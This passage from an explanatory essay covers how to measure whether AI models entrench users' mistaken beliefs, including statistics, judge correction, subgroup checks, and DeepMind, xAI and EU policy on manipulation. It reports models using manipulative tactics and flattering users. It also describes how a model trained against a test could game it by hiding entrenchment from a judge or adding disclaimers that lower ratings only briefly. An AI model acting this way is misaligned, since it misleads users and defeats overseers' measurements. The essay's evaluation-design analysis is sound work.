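Recruiting more people doesn't make up for having too few questions, because the difference between two versions of a model can vary from question to question. A new version might make people surer about antibiotics and less sure about vaccines. If the true difference has a standard deviation of 3 points across questions, the average over 20 questions would estimate the difference for misconceptions in general to within about 1.3 points in either direction, however many people took part. To detect a 1-point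 difference, the company would need at least 70 questions, and more if the number of participants was also limited.

After release, users cost nothing to recruit, but most will ignore a question. If 5% answer, the company has to ask about 152,000 suitable users of each version to get 7,600 answers. A company with a widely used assistant could do this easily for common topics, though the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

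### Correcting a cheap judge with a small survey

A transcript judge can estimate the belief shift in every chat, but its average may be wrong. A survey of a random sample of users can measure that error, and the company can then subtract it:

**estimate = judge's mean over all chats + mean of (survey − judge) over surveyed chats**

Suppose a judge reads all chats about colds and estimates that users moved 3.0 points towards the mistaken belief on average. The company also asks 2,000 of these users for ratings before and after the chat. Their real shifts are 1.8 points lower, on average, than the judge's estimates for the same chats. The corrected estimate is 3.0 − 1.8, or 1.2 points.

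The judge reads so many chats that its own average has almost no random error. The uncertainty comes from the survey. If the gaps between survey and judge have a standard deviation of 20 points:

**95% interval = 1.2 ± 1.96 × 20 / √2,000 ≈ 0.3 to 2.1**

The correction works even if the judge is badly biased, but a judge that correlates weakly with real shifts does little to reduce the number of surveys. The best judge tested by Shen and colleagues had a correlation of 0.46, which left 79% of the variance in real shifts unexplained. The number of surveys needed for a given precision is proportional to the unexplained variance, so using this judge eliminates only about a fifth of the surveys. In the example, the company would need about 2,000 surveys with the judge and 2,500 without it. Halving the number of surveys would require a correlation of about 0.71.

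In practice the saving would probably be smaller, because that judge had each person's starting rating, which a company lacks for users it hasn't surveyed. The company can't give the judge starting ratings for surveyed users only, because the judge's errors would then differ between the two groups and the correction would no longer apply. If the correlation fell to 0.2 without the rating, using the judge would reduce the number of surveys needed by 4%.

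The company also needs a separate survey for each version, because a judge may overestimate shifts more for one than for the other. Comparing two corrected estimates combines their uncertainty. If the estimate for the old version were 0.4 points in an equally large survey, the difference would be 0.8 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 2.0. A judge is therefore more useful for finding topics that need a survey than for deciding which version is worse.

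### Small groups and many comparisons

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a new version of a model moves 2% of mistaken users 30 points towards their error and the other 98% 0.6 points away from it. The mean shift is about zero, so a check based only on the mean would not flag the version.

A new version can make a few users much surer of a mistaken belief while barely changing the mean. To catch this, the company can also measure the share of mistaken users who become much surer, for example by 25 points or more. If that share rises from 10% with the old version to 12% with the new one, about 3,800 people per version are enough to detect the increase. If those extra 2% of users moved by 30 points and nobody else changed, the mean would rise by only 0.6 points, and detecting that would take about 21,000 people per version.

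Harm may also be concentrated in one country or subject. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance (investments in invented funds) and health (invented food supplements). The model was most effective at changing beliefs and behaviour in finance and least effective in health. Results for India differed significantly from those for Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test on British adults discussing politics would have been a poor guide to the model's effect on Indian users asking about supplements.

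Part of the difference between topics may come from the comparison group, which read information cards. In the health study, these cards appeared to be reviews from other people and were unusually persuasive, so the chatbot needed a larger effect to outperform them. A company comparing topics should keep the control condition as similar as possible across them.

Checking every topic and country separately produces false alarms. Even if a new version is as good as the old one, it has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse on any single topic. Across 20 independent topics, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Checking the results every day and stopping when they look bad also makes false alarms more likely.

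The usual remedy is a stricter standard for each topic. With 20 topics, this nearly doubles the sample needed to detect a 1-point difference, to about 14,500 people per version on each topic, or 290,000 per version in total. A solution that needs fewer people is to repeat the test on a new sample when a version fails. A harmless version then has only about a 1% chance, across all 20 topics, of failing twice on the same one. A real problem also has to show up in both tests, so the second sample should be larger than the first.

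### When the right answer is disputed

The procedure depends on someone deciding which beliefs are mistaken. This is easy for the belief that antibiotics work on cold viruses, but medical advice changes, and experts often disagree about the economy or recent history. If the company itself decides which answers are correct, it could end up penalising its assistant for failing to spread the company's opinions.

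It should therefore keep the main test to questions that independent experts answer the same way, publish the reasons for each answer and review the list regularly. For disputed questions it can still use the slope test, which detects whether people move further in the direction they already lean. A positive slope on those questions would be a reason to examine how the assistant presents opposing evidence, but it shouldn't count towards the limit for entrenchment.

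A test restricted to settled questions would miss distorted beliefs about what another person thinks or feels, which made up much of the distortion that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude conversations. A panel of experts can't determine whether a user's sister is angry, for example. A model could pass on questions about antibiotics and still harden users' views of their relatives. Testing how the model responds to one-sided accounts of a quarrel would cover part of this gap.

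### Training a model to pass

Once a measure decides whether a model can launch, developers have a reason to train the model to do well on it, even if they don't mean to cheat. If the test includes questions about antibiotics, they may add training examples in which the assistant explains that antibiotics don't help with colds. This would help users who believe they do, but the assistant might still go along with someone who thinks that antibiotics cure flu. The company should keep some questions secret from the people who train the model and replace them regularly.

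A developer might greatly reduce a model's count of manipulative tactics without reducing its influence on beliefs, for example by training away only appeals to fear and guilt. In exploratory comparisons by Akbulut and colleagues, people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model made such appeals, and more likely to change them where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to fear or guilt when people resisted.

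Training against a transcript judge is riskier still, because the assistant may learn to entrench errors in ways the judge can't detect. The survey can help reveal this. In the earlier example, the judge's mean was 3.0 and the correction was −1.8. Suppose the next version's judge mean falls to 0.5 but its correction becomes +1.0. The judge's score has improved, but the corrected estimate has risen from 1.2 to 1.5. If real shifts keep rising relative to the judge's estimates from one version to the next, the company should stop relying on the judge.

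A belief survey can also mislead, for example if the assistant learns to end chats with a disclaimer that lowers users' belief ratings for only a few minutes. Surveying a sample of users again a week later would help detect this. An outside evaluator with its own questions would be better still, because the developer couldn't prepare the model for those questions.

### What developers test

Google DeepMind already tests whether its models change people's beliefs. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2026)* includes a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The definition doesn't quantify "substantially",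 and Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory. The framework also uses alert thresholds to identify models that may reach the level before their next assessment.

*Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report (2025)* describes a test with 610 people, who rated their views before and after either talking to a chatbot or reading flashcards. The researchers told the chatbot to persuade people and offered it manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both outperformed the flashcards on most measures of belief and behaviour. The two models didn't differ significantly, and the results didn't come near the alert thresholds.

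The comparison between the two models can't rule out a moderate increase in how often people changed their beliefs, because at most 421 people talked to each model. Even with that many, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, such as 50% of people changing their belief with one model and 60% with the other. Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, including in simulated chats where it was told only to help the user decide.

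Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its model tests on the human studies by Akbulut and colleagues. Those studies count two kinds of change separately. A belief "flips" if the person switches to the model's side, and it "strengthens" if someone who was neutral or already agreed becomes surer. Counting strengthened beliefs is a step towards measuring entrenchment. But the researchers assigned the position the model argued for, so the count includes people who grew surer of something true, and the studies don't show what an ordinary assistant does when a mistaken user asks it for help.

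*xAI's Grok 4.20 System Card (2026)* lists manipulation beside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a capability that xAI assesses. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also referred to manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models. A company can assess manipulation without human participants, so these mentions alone don't show that it measured belief change.

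### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also places duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers these companies a voluntary way to show they comply with those duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter.

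*Future of Life Institute's Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must:

- run evaluations that meet at least the current state of the art
- define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached
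- let qualified outside evaluators test the model, with some exceptions
- monitor the model after release, for example through user feedback or privacy-preserving logs
- report the results to the EU's AI Office.

The code requires rigorous evaluations and gives large enough samples and measures of statistical power as examples of rigour, but it doesn't prescribe a before-and-after belief test or set a limit in points on belief change. A company would find it hard to defend relying on a study too small to detect a serious problem. Evaluations must also match the way people are expected to use the model, which is an argument for including memory and ordinary instructions.

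It is less clear that the code covers an assistant that just agrees with people, because nobody is targeting Colin or strategically distorting his beliefs. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar gap, since it treats manipulation as a risk of misuse. Signatories to the code must also look for other risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A company could decide that widespread entrenchment of mistaken medical beliefs is one of them, although the code doesn't name it.

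The two documents also differ on when a new version needs a fresh assessment. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment if a later version's meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. An update that made a model more flattering but no more capable might not qualify. The code also counts changes in a model's tendencies, including those caused by further training. If such a change seriously weakens the company's case that the risks are acceptable, the company must complete a new assessment before releasing the changed model. Whether an update like the one to GPT-4o would require this depends on whether the company's original case addressed sycophancy.
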